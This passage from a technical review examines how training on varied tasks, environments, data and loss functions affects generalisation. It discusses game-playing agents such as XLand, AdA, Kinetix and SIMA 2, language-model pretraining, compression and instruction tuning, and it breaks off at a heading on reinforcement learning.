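It is also unclear how to apply these thresholds to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure how varied those tasks are. A page of a chemistry textbook might count as one task or dozens. This matters to developers because, below the threshold, training the networks on more data without adding new tasks made them worse at learning new ones.

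## How far did agents trained across many simulated worlds generalise?

Researchers who generate video games by computer can count the tasks exactly, which nobody can do for a page of text, and can keep some out of training. They can then test directly whether training an agent on varied games produces general ability. The games can vary in their layouts (where the walls are), their goals (what earns reward) or their rules (what happens when the agent acts). An agent that copes with new layouts may still fail when the goals or rules change.

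### Procgen: new levels of one game

Many game-playing agents of the 2010s were trained and tested on the same levels, so a high score could mean that the agent had memorised the levels. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates the levels, and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, then tested them on new levels of the same game.

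Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, the gap closed only when agents trained on about 10,000 levels. Past a certain number, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues thought this was because a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, in which easy levels teach skills that the hard ones require.

This matches the small regression and image experiments, where networks memorised the tasks when trained on a few and learned a general method when trained on many. But each of these Procgen agents trained on a single game, so the goal, the controls and the rules were always familiar.

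### XLand: new goals

In 2021 DeepMind varied the goals as well. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space in which a program builds each task from three parts:

- The world is a landscape of platforms and ramps, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours.
- The game gives each of up to three players a goal.
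- The co-players are other agents with goals of their own.

The program makes goals by joining simple relations, such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding", with "and", "or" and "not". A goal might be either to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or to keep an opponent in view. An episode lasts two minutes, or 900 time steps, and the agent earns one point for every step in which its goal is true. It receives its goal and a first-person view, but not its score or the other players' goals.

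Most random tasks teach an agent nothing, because it either can't do them at all or can do them already. Before training on a task, the agent therefore tried it ten times, and so did a control that acted at random. One illustrative setting of the filter rejects a task in any of three cases:

- The agent scored more than 450 points on any attempt, so the task is too easy.
- The agent did not beat the control by more than 2 points on every attempt, so the task is too hard.
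- The control averaged 5 points or more, so the task needs no skill.

These thresholds also changed during training. Several agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and a clearly weaker agent was periodically replaced by a copy of a stronger one with slightly altered settings. As the agents improved, the filter selected stronger opponents and more competitive games, although nobody had specified that progression.

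The researchers trained five generations this way, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the last. In the first two generations, an agent that reached its goal earned further reward for undoing it and for then reaching it again, which encouraged agents to move things around. Without this reward and the filter, agents starting from scratch learned nothing useful. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which covered about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

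Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 generated tasks held out from training. It scored on every task that a person could have solved. This was an easy test, since one point out of a possible 900 was enough, but other results were also good. The agent reached 112 per cent of a benchmark set by other trained agents on the median task, and at least 82 per cent on nine tasks in ten.

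### Hide and seek, and the chasm

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, and the agent scored on 36 of them. In hide and seek, the best fourth-generation agent moved erratically when hiding. The final agent, from the fifth generation, ran directly away from the seeker, often up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform. When seeking, it followed the hider closely, whereas the fourth-generation agent stood still once it had spotted the hider. To measure the final agent's progress, the researchers took 13 snapshots of it during training and played every pair against each other in 1,000 worlds. The agent got better at both hiding and seeking, although it never trained on hide and seek.

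However, it had trained on games in which its goal was to see another player who was busy with something else, so hide and seek was a new combination of familiar parts. Parter and colleagues' evolved circuits could also handle this kind of novelty.

The failures are more informative, because several have an identifiable cause:

- In one task, a chasm separated the agent from an object it had to reach. The agent fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a place from which there was no escape.
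- Some tasks required several ramps in a row to climb from floor to floor. The agent never managed it.
- In another task, the co-player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent had to lead it to a particular floor. It could have discovered this by moving and watching what the co-player did, but it never ran that experiment.

The best-known success is also less impressive than it looks. In one episode, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation excluded from training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. DeepMind acknowledged that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", and the agent is listed as never having scored on a hand-written task that required using objects to climb to a higher floor.

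A little more training fixed some of the failures. After a further 30 minutes of training on individual hand-written tasks, the agent's average score rose from 39 to 77 per cent of the theoretical maximum. An untrained network given the same 30 minutes averaged 9 per cent and usually scored nothing. With this practice, the agent learned to lead the follower in the easier version of that task. Varied training had given it a good starting point for learning, even on tasks it could not do without further practice.

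### AdA: new rules, learned within minutes

The XLand agent had to act on a new task without practice. DeepMind's next agent, AdA, could practise, but its weights stayed fixed, so it had to learn from what it remembered. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules to XLand that resemble chemical reactions. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often could not see some or all of the rules, so it had to discover them by experiment.

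Each task consisted of several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but the agent kept its memory. Training tasks had up to six trials each and came from a pool of 25 billion tasks. A filter again favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

AdA's score rose with extra trials on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In one hand-written task, certain pairs of objects disappeared when they met, which could make the goal unreachable. AdA tried different pairs in the early trials, found one that worked, and then repeated the solution more efficiently. After eight trials, it did almost as well as a version trained directly on such tasks.

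The researchers also gave 30 hand-written tasks to human players. Over the first few trials, AdA improved at least as quickly as the players did. Both learned within minutes, since thirteen trials take less than nine minutes. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable, because the players complained of lag. People solved some tasks that AdA did not, including one that required using an object as a tool to push another, which almost never happened in the training tasks.

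Several things made AdA adapt better:

- Model size. The researchers varied the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million weights. Larger networks scored higher, and the advantage grew with the number of trials, so size helped learning more than it helped first attempts.
- Memory. A network that could look back over more of its experience scored higher, particularly on the tasks where it did worst. A standard recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed summary, failed to adapt.
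- The task pool. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network.

The last finding fits Raventós and colleagues' result that a larger network can need more tasks before it stops memorising them. Even 200 million tasks were too few, though many of them must have been near-copies, since they combined just 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games.

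AdA's ability to learn also generalised only some way beyond its training conditions. Agents trained with up to six trials stopped improving after about thirteen, while those trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory kept adapting for more than half an hour.

### Kinetix: new bodies and machines

XLand agents always have the same body, but in *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) the agent controls whatever motors and thrusters a two-dimensional scene contains. These may belong to a car, a walking robot, a rocket or a pinball table. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching anything red.

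A program generated tens of millions of random scenes. Many were trivial or impossible, so the researchers chose scenes by "learnability", defined as

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the scene. Learnability is 0.25 for a scene the agent solves half the time, about 0.05 for one it solves 5 per cent of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Two other curriculum methods did no better than random selection. One was a version of the method that had worked well for AdA, so a good curriculum for one kind of world may not suit another.

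After 5 billion steps of training, the researchers tested the agents on 74 human-designed scenes. Agents trained on small scenes solved most of the small test scenes at the first attempt. Agents solved fewer of the medium scenes. Progress on large scenes was slow and sometimes reversed, perhaps because random scenes with many parts are more likely to be impossible, so agents learn less from them.

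The agent had nevertheless learned something general about movement. When the researchers placed a blue target out of reach at the top of the screen, it could steer a car or a rocket underneath it. It did somewhat worse with a jointed snake and worse still with randomly assembled bodies.

The benefit of training on random scenes is clearer when the agent trains further on a single scene. In one scene, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on that scene never reached the target in a billion steps, because backing up first took it further away. The general agent succeeded about 5 per cent of the time before any training on the scene, so it had some successes to learn from, and a little extra training made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues warn that this was exceptional, happening on only 2 of the 74 scenes. On another scene, the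 general agent learned more slowly than an agent trained from scratch, an example of negative transfer.

The test scenes were new, but the generator could in principle have produced any of them. Kinetix is therefore a hard test of generalisation within a very broad family of scenes, but it provides little evidence of how well agents generalise beyond that family.

### Gato: 604 tasks in one network

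XLand, AdA and Kinetix each drew their tasks from one simulator. *A Generalist Agent* (Scott Reed and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, whose tasks had much less in common. A single network with 1.2 billion weights learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots and stacking blocks with a real robot arm, and also learned to caption images and hold conversations. It learned by imitating recordings, mostly of specialised agents, instead of by trial and error. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, it scored at least half as well as the expert it had imitated.

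Gato gained broad skill by training on many tasks, but its results on tests of general capability were weaker. The researchers kept four tasks out of training, then trained Gato further on a small number of demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped on three of the tasks but not on the fourth, the Atari game Boxing, although Gato had trained on many other Atari games. Atari games look different and need different strategies, so practising some of them may help little with another. Gato also could not learn a new task from a demonstration in its input, because its memory was too short to hold enough of the demonstration.

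### SIMA 2: a language model inside the agent

SIMA, an agent DeepMind introduced in 2024, learned to follow short instructions such as "climb the ladder" in commercial video games, using the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person would. Its understanding of language came only from descriptions of those games. Its successor had a different source of variety, because it was built on Gemini, Google's language model, which had already trained on a vast amount of text and images. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) trained a small version of Gemini on recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. Training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

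In those ten environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players, although it was weaker at combat and gathering resources. The researchers also tested both agents in two games that neither had trained on, the Viking village-building game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each. SIMA 1 completed only 2 of 50 types of Minecraft task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26.

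SIMA 2 combined language training with game training, and did much better than models with only one of the two. Without game training, the smaller Gemini model succeeded on 3.2 per cent of tasks in the ten environments, and the larger one on 7.0 per cent. SIMA 1, which had only game training, could barely act in an unfamiliar game. The combination probably worked better because Gemini's earlier training covered what a campfire or a zombie is, and the game recordings taught it how to move towards one. SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French and Mandarin, although all its game training was in English.

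SIMA 2 also differed from SIMA 1 in its training methods and data, so comparing the two does not isolate the value of a language model. Minecraft was "unseen" only in the sense that SIMA 2 had never played it. Gemini had probably encountered descriptions of the tasks, since the internet is full of writing about the game. ASKA is a better test because it came out only in 2024, but it shares crafting, building and fighting with the training games. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the games researcher Julian Togelius described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode" and called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded.

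People with general gaming experience who had never played these games succeeded on about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of the ASKA tasks. Bolton and colleagues conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing the games for the first time, although they warn against drawing much from the comparison. People often ran out of time, whereas SIMA 2 tended to fail because it explored badly.

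The researchers could use only the human players' first attempts, because after two or three tasks people had learned how the game worked and no longer counted as beginners. People learned a great deal from a few minutes of play, while SIMA 2 had a short memory and needed further training to improve much. That difference may matter more than the scores, because Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill.

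The game training also made the agent worse at some other tasks. It scored 8 per cent lower than the original Gemini on a coding test, 15 per cent lower on competition mathematics and 20 per cent lower on graduate-level science questions. The researchers call this a "minor regression", but the drop in science is large.

### Environments without end

People had designed either the worlds that all these agents trained in or the generators that produced those worlds. In *AI-GAs* (2019), the AI researcher Jeff Clune proposed automating that work too. An AI-generating algorithm would search for network designs, learning algorithms and environments in which to train them. He modelled this on evolution, which produced intelligence without a plan by continually creating new problems and new organisms to solve them. Ideally, the search would cover every possible kind of environment, a property he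 called Darwin-completeness.

In 2019 Clune, Rui Wang and colleagues published POET, an algorithm that invented obstacle courses for simulated walkers and trained the walkers at the same time. It kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and sometimes moved a walker from one course to another. Some walkers eventually crossed courses that direct training could not solve, because they had first learned something useful on other courses. But every course was a stretch of ground with stumps, gaps and slopes, so POET could never invent a different kind of task, such as chess. XLand and AdA had far more varied tasks, but their task generators were also limited.

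More recent attempts use large AI models to widen the range of training environments. *OMNI-EPIC* (2025), by Maxence Faldor, Clune and colleagues, uses language models to write new environments as code and to judge which are interesting enough to train on. SIMA 2, which Clune also worked on, trained in worlds created by Genie 3, a network that generates a navigable scene from a description and predicts how it changes after each action. Gemini set the tasks and scored the agent's attempts from video, so this training needed no human players. After practising in city scenes, SIMA 2 improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. For example, it got better at finding a red mushroom after training on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop.

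The same method worked in ASKA, where SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After repeated rounds of practice, it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played for hours. However, Gemini scored the attempts in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning what Gemini scores highly. Better evidence of improvement is that an agent trained by this method on tasks Gemini chose could follow a person's instructions far enough through the game to build a shelter within an hour.

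It is too early to say, as Bolton and colleagues do, that Genie is a "universal world model" that fulfils Clune's idea of covering every environment. The tasks in Genie's worlds mostly involved finding a way to an object, and a network trained on existing recordings may mainly produce worlds that behave like those it has seen. If so, an endless supply of scenes would be more like endless Procgen levels than like the new problems that evolution produces.

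### Layouts, goals and rules

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish between adding tasks and adding environments. A new task has a different goal or starting position. A new environment changes the rules of interaction, meaning the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes or the feedback it receives. They argue that adding tasks makes agents better within one set of rules, and that agents must train on many sets of rules before they can adapt to unfamiliar ones.

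The experiments can be sorted in this way by asking what was new in the test and what the agent could still rely on.

| Agent | New in the test | Unchanged from training |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen agents | Layouts | Goal, controls and rules of the game |
| XLand agent | Layouts, goals and opponents | Body, physics and the relations that make up goals |
| AdA | Layouts, goals and reaction rules | Body, physics and the form that rules take |
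| Kinetix agents | Layouts, bodies and machines | Goal, physics and types of part |
| SIMA 2 | Whole games, with new menus and mechanics | Keyboard, mouse and many of the activities |

Agents generalised well to new layouts and to new combinations of familiar goals. AdA also learned unfamiliar rules quickly, provided that they took a familiar form. SIMA 2 generalised furthest beyond its training games, but it relied on knowledge that people had written down, so varied environments alone cannot explain its success. There is no evidence that training in simulations helped any of these agents with a subject as different as algebra or law, and SIMA 2 got worse at mathematics, coding and science after its game training. Agents mostly failed when a test broke an assumption that had held throughout training, such as that every hole has a way out.

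Zhang and colleagues' claim that new rules matter more than new tasks is plausible but hard to check against these results. AdA's comparison of task pools comes closest to a test, since its games varied in both reaction rules and goals. But the larger pool had more than twelve times as many worlds and ten times as many games, so we can't tell whether the agents benefited from the extra layouts, goals or rules. Separating these effects would require pools of equal size that differ in only one of the three.

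## Can one loss function produce many skills, or are many needed?

SIMA 2 generalised further than the other agents largely because DeepMind built it on a language model. Language models get much of their breadth from pretraining, a long first stage in which one loss measures how badly the model predicted the next word. Three kinds of variety could explain that breadth, and people often run them together:

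- Varied data under one loss. The model predicts the next word in recipes, court judgments and computer code.
- Varied tasks. Developers train the model to translate, summarise and answer questions, and score every answer by the same formula.
- Varied loss functions. The model also learns to match pictures with captions or to earn reward, and each of these has its own formula.

### How predicting words includes other tasks

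Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If it gives the actual next word probability $p$, its loss on that word is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of 0.1 means a loss of 3.3 bits, and a probability of 0.9 means a loss of 0.15 bits.

A language model can predict many words from grammar or a familiar phrase, but predicting others requires calculation, as in "The ticket cost £17 and the guidebook £8, so Maria paid £". A model that can add can put nearly all its probability on 25, whereas one that can predict only that a price comes next has to spread its probability over many numbers.

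To predict some words reliably, a model also has to keep track of what a person believes as well as what is true. One example is the next word of this passage: "Anna put her keys in the drawer and went out. Ben moved them to the shelf. When Anna came back, she looked for her keys in the". The keys are on the shelf, but the next word is probably "drawer", because Anna doesn't know that Ben moved them.

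The loss is the same for the arithmetic and psychology passages, and nobody has to label which is which. Varied text contains many tasks because predicting different words requires different abilities.

But the incentive to learn any one ability can be tiny. If one word in 10,000 depends on addition, and learning to add cuts the loss on those words from 3.3 bits to 0.15, the average loss falls by only about 0.0003 bits. A model can also lower its loss by memorizing sums instead of learning to add. A large network can store the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers.

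### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 was an early demonstration of how much a model can learn this way. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Alec Radford and colleagues trained it to predict the text of 8 million web pages, then gave it standard language tests it had not been trained on (zero-shot testing). It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, matching or beating three of four earlier systems that had trained on examples from CoQA. GPT-2 also wrote crude summaries when "TL;DR:" came after an article, since people on the web often write that before a summary. But it correctly answered only about 4 per cent of one set of factual questions.

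GPT-3, which came a year after GPT-2 and had more than 100 times as many weights, scored 81.5 on CoQA. It also answered 64 per cent of the questions in a trivia test correctly when given no examples, and 71 per cent when its input included some examples.

GPT-3's arithmetic fell between memorising sums and knowing how to add. With a few examples in its input, it got every two-digit addition right, 80 per cent of three-digit ones and 9 per cent of five-digit ones. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so the model was not just repeating sums it had read. But its accuracy dropped on longer numbers, where a reliable method of carrying digits would still have worked.

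GPT-3 was larger than GPT-2 and trained on more text, so the improvement doesn't tell us how much variety contributed.

### A text model that compresses pictures and sound

Questions and summaries are common on the web, so a harder test is to give a text model something that isn't text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) did this by using language models to compress files. Arithmetic coding can store each symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that symbol. This is also the model's loss on the symbol, so a better predictor makes smaller files. A byte normally takes 8 bits, but it takes only about 1 if the model gave it a probability of one half.

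The researchers cut photographs into small grey patches and speech into short clips, and converted both into text characters. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights that had trained on websites, books and code, predicted the characters one at a time. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn about pictures only from the patch in its input. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

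| Compressor | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, according to the paper's abstract | 43.4% | 16.4% |
| Chinchilla, according to its table of results | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| PNG, designed for images | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| gzip, designed for any file | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 215.8% | 228.2% |

The two sets of figures for Chinchilla conflict, but it beats the standard programs in both. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review by some of the same researchers, uses the less favourable set and interprets the result as a sign that text models learn to find and use general-purpose patterns.

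One objection is that these figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each set of test data was only one gigabyte. Counting the model raises the compressed size above 14,000 per cent of the original. Chinchilla is therefore useless as a practical compressor, but the objection does not explain how a text model came to predict pixels.

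A better objection is that predicting pixels may require little understanding of pictures. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a model can use this pattern to compress the photograph well without recognising what it shows. When Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla complete half-finished images, the results were incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. They also say it is possible, though unlikely, that some websites contained images or sound encoded as text.

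Training on text alone is not enough, since the small network trained on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the files. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained more small networks, with up to about 20 million weights, each on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or a mixture. A network trained on all three got only 55 gigabytes of each, yet it compressed each almost as well as a network trained on that medium alone. But no network beat the standard compression programs on a medium missing from its training.

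Transfer to new media must therefore appear somewhere between 20 million weights and the billion or more in the larger models. Those models also trained on more text from more varied sources, and the 2026 review does not establish how much of the difference comes from size and how much from data.

### Training on random programs

The most varied training data would include every pattern that a computer can produce. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor for such data, now called Solomonoff induction. It gives each program that could have produced the sequence so far a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. Legg and Hutter later weighted environments similarly.

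Suppose only two programs fit the sequence 010101. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever, and the other is 14 bits long and switches to all 1s after the sixth digit. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the next digit is 0 with probability 16/17. If a 1 appears instead, only the longer program remains. In general, if the shortest program that generates the data is $N$ bits long, this method makes fewer than $N$ errors and then predicts perfectly.

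Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute exactly. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate it. They generated random programs in a minimal programming language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict the output. They proved that training on such data would produce Solomonoff's predictor in the limit, if the network were powerful enough and training always found the best solution.

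The practical results were modest. The researchers tested the networks on 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained only on the output of random programs transferred best, but their accuracy was only slightly better than random guessing. In another experiment with simpler sequences, a large transformer matched the best possible predictor at the training length of 256 symbols, but transformers failed on sequences of 1,024.

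A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but random programs rarely do anything people care about. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that developers can favour more interesting programs without losing the theoretical guarantee, and their own method yielded 137 times as many of them. They acknowledge that human text still fits human tasks much better, because people wrote it.

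*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports a deeper objection by Sterkenburg, who found that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. No computable predictor can learn every pattern, because given any such predictor of 0s and 1s, someone can write a program that runs it and always outputs the digit it gives the lower probability. The predictor will never learn to predict the program's output, whereas Solomonoff induction eventually would.

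Even a predictor that is nearly ideal on average can fail badly at rare tasks. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, considered a predictor whose expected loss over a whole sequence is within $\eta$ bits of the best possible. In an environment that makes up a share $w$ of the training distribution, its extra error can be as large as about

$$\frac{\eta}{w}$$

If the gap is 0.01 bits and an environment supplies one sequence in a thousand, the extra error in that environment could be around 10, although the average over all environments would be only around 0.01. The proof uses a predictor that is perfect except after an opening that almost never occurs in training, when it guesses at random for a while.

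This is a worst case, and real networks may do much better. But it shows that a network can have a low average loss and still fail at a rare task. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add data for important but uncommon tasks.

### Video models that find edges and solve mazes

Losses other than text prediction can also produce many skills. Video generators typically learn by removing noise that developers have added to videos. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's video generator Veo 3 could do other visual tasks. They gave it a picture and a written instruction, and took the video it generated as its answer. For example, to make it find the edges in a photograph, they asked it to turn the edges into black outlines and fade out everything else.

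Veo 3 had at least some success at a wide range of the 62 tasks tried informally. In more careful tests on seven tasks, it scored 0.77 at finding edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system, and solved 78 per cent of small mazes. Veo 2, released only months earlier, solved 14 per cent of the mazes.

Those scores come from the best of ten attempts, which makes the model look more reliable than it is. A system that succeeds on one attempt in five will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89 per cent of the time. The scores also depended on how the prompt was worded. On one symmetry puzzle, the best prompt scored 64 percentage points higher than the worst.

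It is also hard to be sure that Veo solved the tasks itself, because a language model rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles, but they found that a separate language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. Veo also separated objects from their background better when asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are common in its training videos.

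Di, Wang and Xie (2026) point out in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* that nobody outside the companies that make image generators can check whether the models were trained on related tasks. They therefore included tests on manga and paintings, where few people have outlined objects to create training data. Google's Nano Banana Pro, an image generator, scored 55.9 out of 100 at marking objects in manga, while the best specialised system scored 18.0. The specialised systems still did better on ordinary photographs.

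Other image generators scored far lower on manga, with 28.4 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 9.2 for the open model Flux.2. Learning to generate images therefore does not guarantee this skill, and the companies' undisclosed data and training may explain much of the difference.

Producing convincing video doesn't require much reasoning either. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, the video model Kling 1.6 scored 77.0 per cent for visual quality but reached the right result only 1.6 per cent of the time.

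### Training on instructions

A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers deal with this through instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks, each written as an instruction paired with a good answer. The loss is usually still next-word prediction, so instruction tuning adds variety in tasks and data but not in loss functions.

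Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested whether tuning a model on many tasks helps it with new kinds of task in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They sorted about 60 datasets into types, such as translation and reading comprehension, and tested the model only on types it had not been tuned on. Their tuned model, with 137 billion weights, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples in the prompt. But tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at the new types. They suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

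Hyung Won Chung and colleagues increased the number of tasks to 1,836 in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), but most of the improvement came from the first 282. The later tasks may have been too similar to the earlier ones, which would fit Goddard and colleagues' finding that many similar tasks don't help with distant ones. Alternatively, tuning may mainly teach a model to express what it learned in pretraining. This is plausible because tuning their largest model took only 0.2 per cent as much computation as pretraining it.

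Image and video models show the same pattern. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, an image generator that matched or beat specialised systems at several visual tasks after light instruction tuning. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) reports that a pretrained video generator learned to estimate depth about as well as leading systems while using 7 to 500 times less training data. In both cases, brief training on tasks was enough because the model had already learned so much from its pretraining loss.

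### Mixed losses and conflicting updates

Some developers use several objectives during pretraining. Yi Tay and colleagues trained UL2, a 2022 Google model, on a mixture of three tasks: filling short gaps in a text, filling long or very frequent gaps, and continuing a passage from its beginning. UL2, with 20 billion weights, beat the much larger GPT-3 on a standard set of language tests when the prompts included no examples. In a follow-up, Tay and colleagues briefly trained PaLM, an existing model with 540 billion weights, on the same mixture. They estimated that the resulting model matched the original PaLM's performance with about half the computation.

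UL2 is good evidence that mixing objectives can make training more efficient. It is weaker evidence for varied loss functions, because all three tasks score the model by the probability it gave to the missing words, so UL2 could equally be described as training on three tasks with one loss function.

Training on several tasks or losses can also cause harm, because an update that helps one may hurt another. Suppose a network has two weights. The gradient of a loss lists how fast it rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient is (2, 0) for task A and (−1, 1) for task B. Training on task A alone with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.2, 0), which lowers A's loss by 0.4 and raises B's by 0.2. Training on the sum of the two gradients, (1, 1), with the same step size lowers A's loss by 0.2 and leaves B's unchanged.

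Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). When two gradients conflict, their method removes from each the part that opposes the other. In this example, A's gradient becomes (1, 1) and B's becomes (0, 1), which add up to (1, 2). The resulting step lowers A's loss by 0.2 and B's by 0.1.

Yu and colleagues found that this helped in robot control and image recognition. Vitaly Kurin and colleagues later found that simply adding the losses worked as well as such methods, provided that researchers applied the usual techniques for stabilising training (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). Conflicts between individual updates therefore don't necessarily make the finished network worse.

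A model's capacity may matter more than the number of loss functions. Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained language models of a fixed size on more and more languages. At first, adding languages improved performance on those with little text. Beyond a certain number, average performance fell, though it fell less in larger models.

### Do more tasks leave fewer possible representations?

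Competition for space could also be useful if it forces tasks to share, as Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They reason that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them, where a representation is the set of numbers the network uses to encode an input internally. If there were 1,000 ways to encode photographs and each task ruled out half of those that remained, only about one would be left after ten tasks. Networks that can do many things should therefore end up with similar representations, which Huh and colleagues think will reflect the structure of the world that produced the data.

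A representation that works for ten tasks must also work for any five of them, so adding tasks can never increase the number of suitable representations. But adding tasks may not reduce that number much, because an encoding that works for recognising cats may already work for dogs. A large network could also keep separate encodings for separate tasks instead of sharing one. And a representation that works for every training task may not work for a new task that depends on different information.

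To test for convergence, Huh and colleagues used about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each pair, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision network and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The lists overlapped more for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Huh and colleagues were unsure whether to call that strong agreement. Among 78 vision networks they also compared, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

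Later results are mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate between the representations of different text models without any matching examples, which would be very difficult if the representations had little structure in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the resemblance is due to chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which inputs were close neighbours.

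These studies test whether representations are similar, but not whether the number of tasks caused the similarity. Networks that can do more tasks are usually also larger and trained on more data, and many are trained on mostly the same websites. A direct test would be to train networks of the same size on the same inputs and vary only the number of tasks.

### Which kind of variety deserves the credit?

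The evidence is strongest for training on varied data. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues kept the loss and the total amount of data the same, so the networks trained on mixed data must have gained their broader skill from the mixture. No comparable evidence shows that a system needs many loss functions to acquire many skills, and predicting text and removing noise from video have each produced a wide range of skills. Additional losses may still improve the results, and most leading language models now go through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

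Varied data is much harder to separate from varied tasks. A web page that gives a recipe in French and English adds both new text and a small exercise in translation. Instruction tuning has the same problem, because each new task comes with new examples. Researchers could separate the two by using the same documents to build one training set with a single task and another with hundreds, then training otherwise identical models on each.

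Even that experiment would have to be run at several model sizes. Instruction tuning made large models better at new kinds of task but made small ones worse, and only large text models compressed images well, so a result from small networks could be wrong for large ones.

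## Does reinforcement learning in many environments help language models outside them?

In pretraining, a language model reads text about a huge range of tasks but only practises predicting words. Developers therefore train most leading models further by reinforcement learning, often on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as equations, computer code and puzzles. These models start with far more knowledge than game-playing agents that learn from scratch, so practice in one environment might help them more in other environments than it helps those agents.

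### Problems that a program can set and mark

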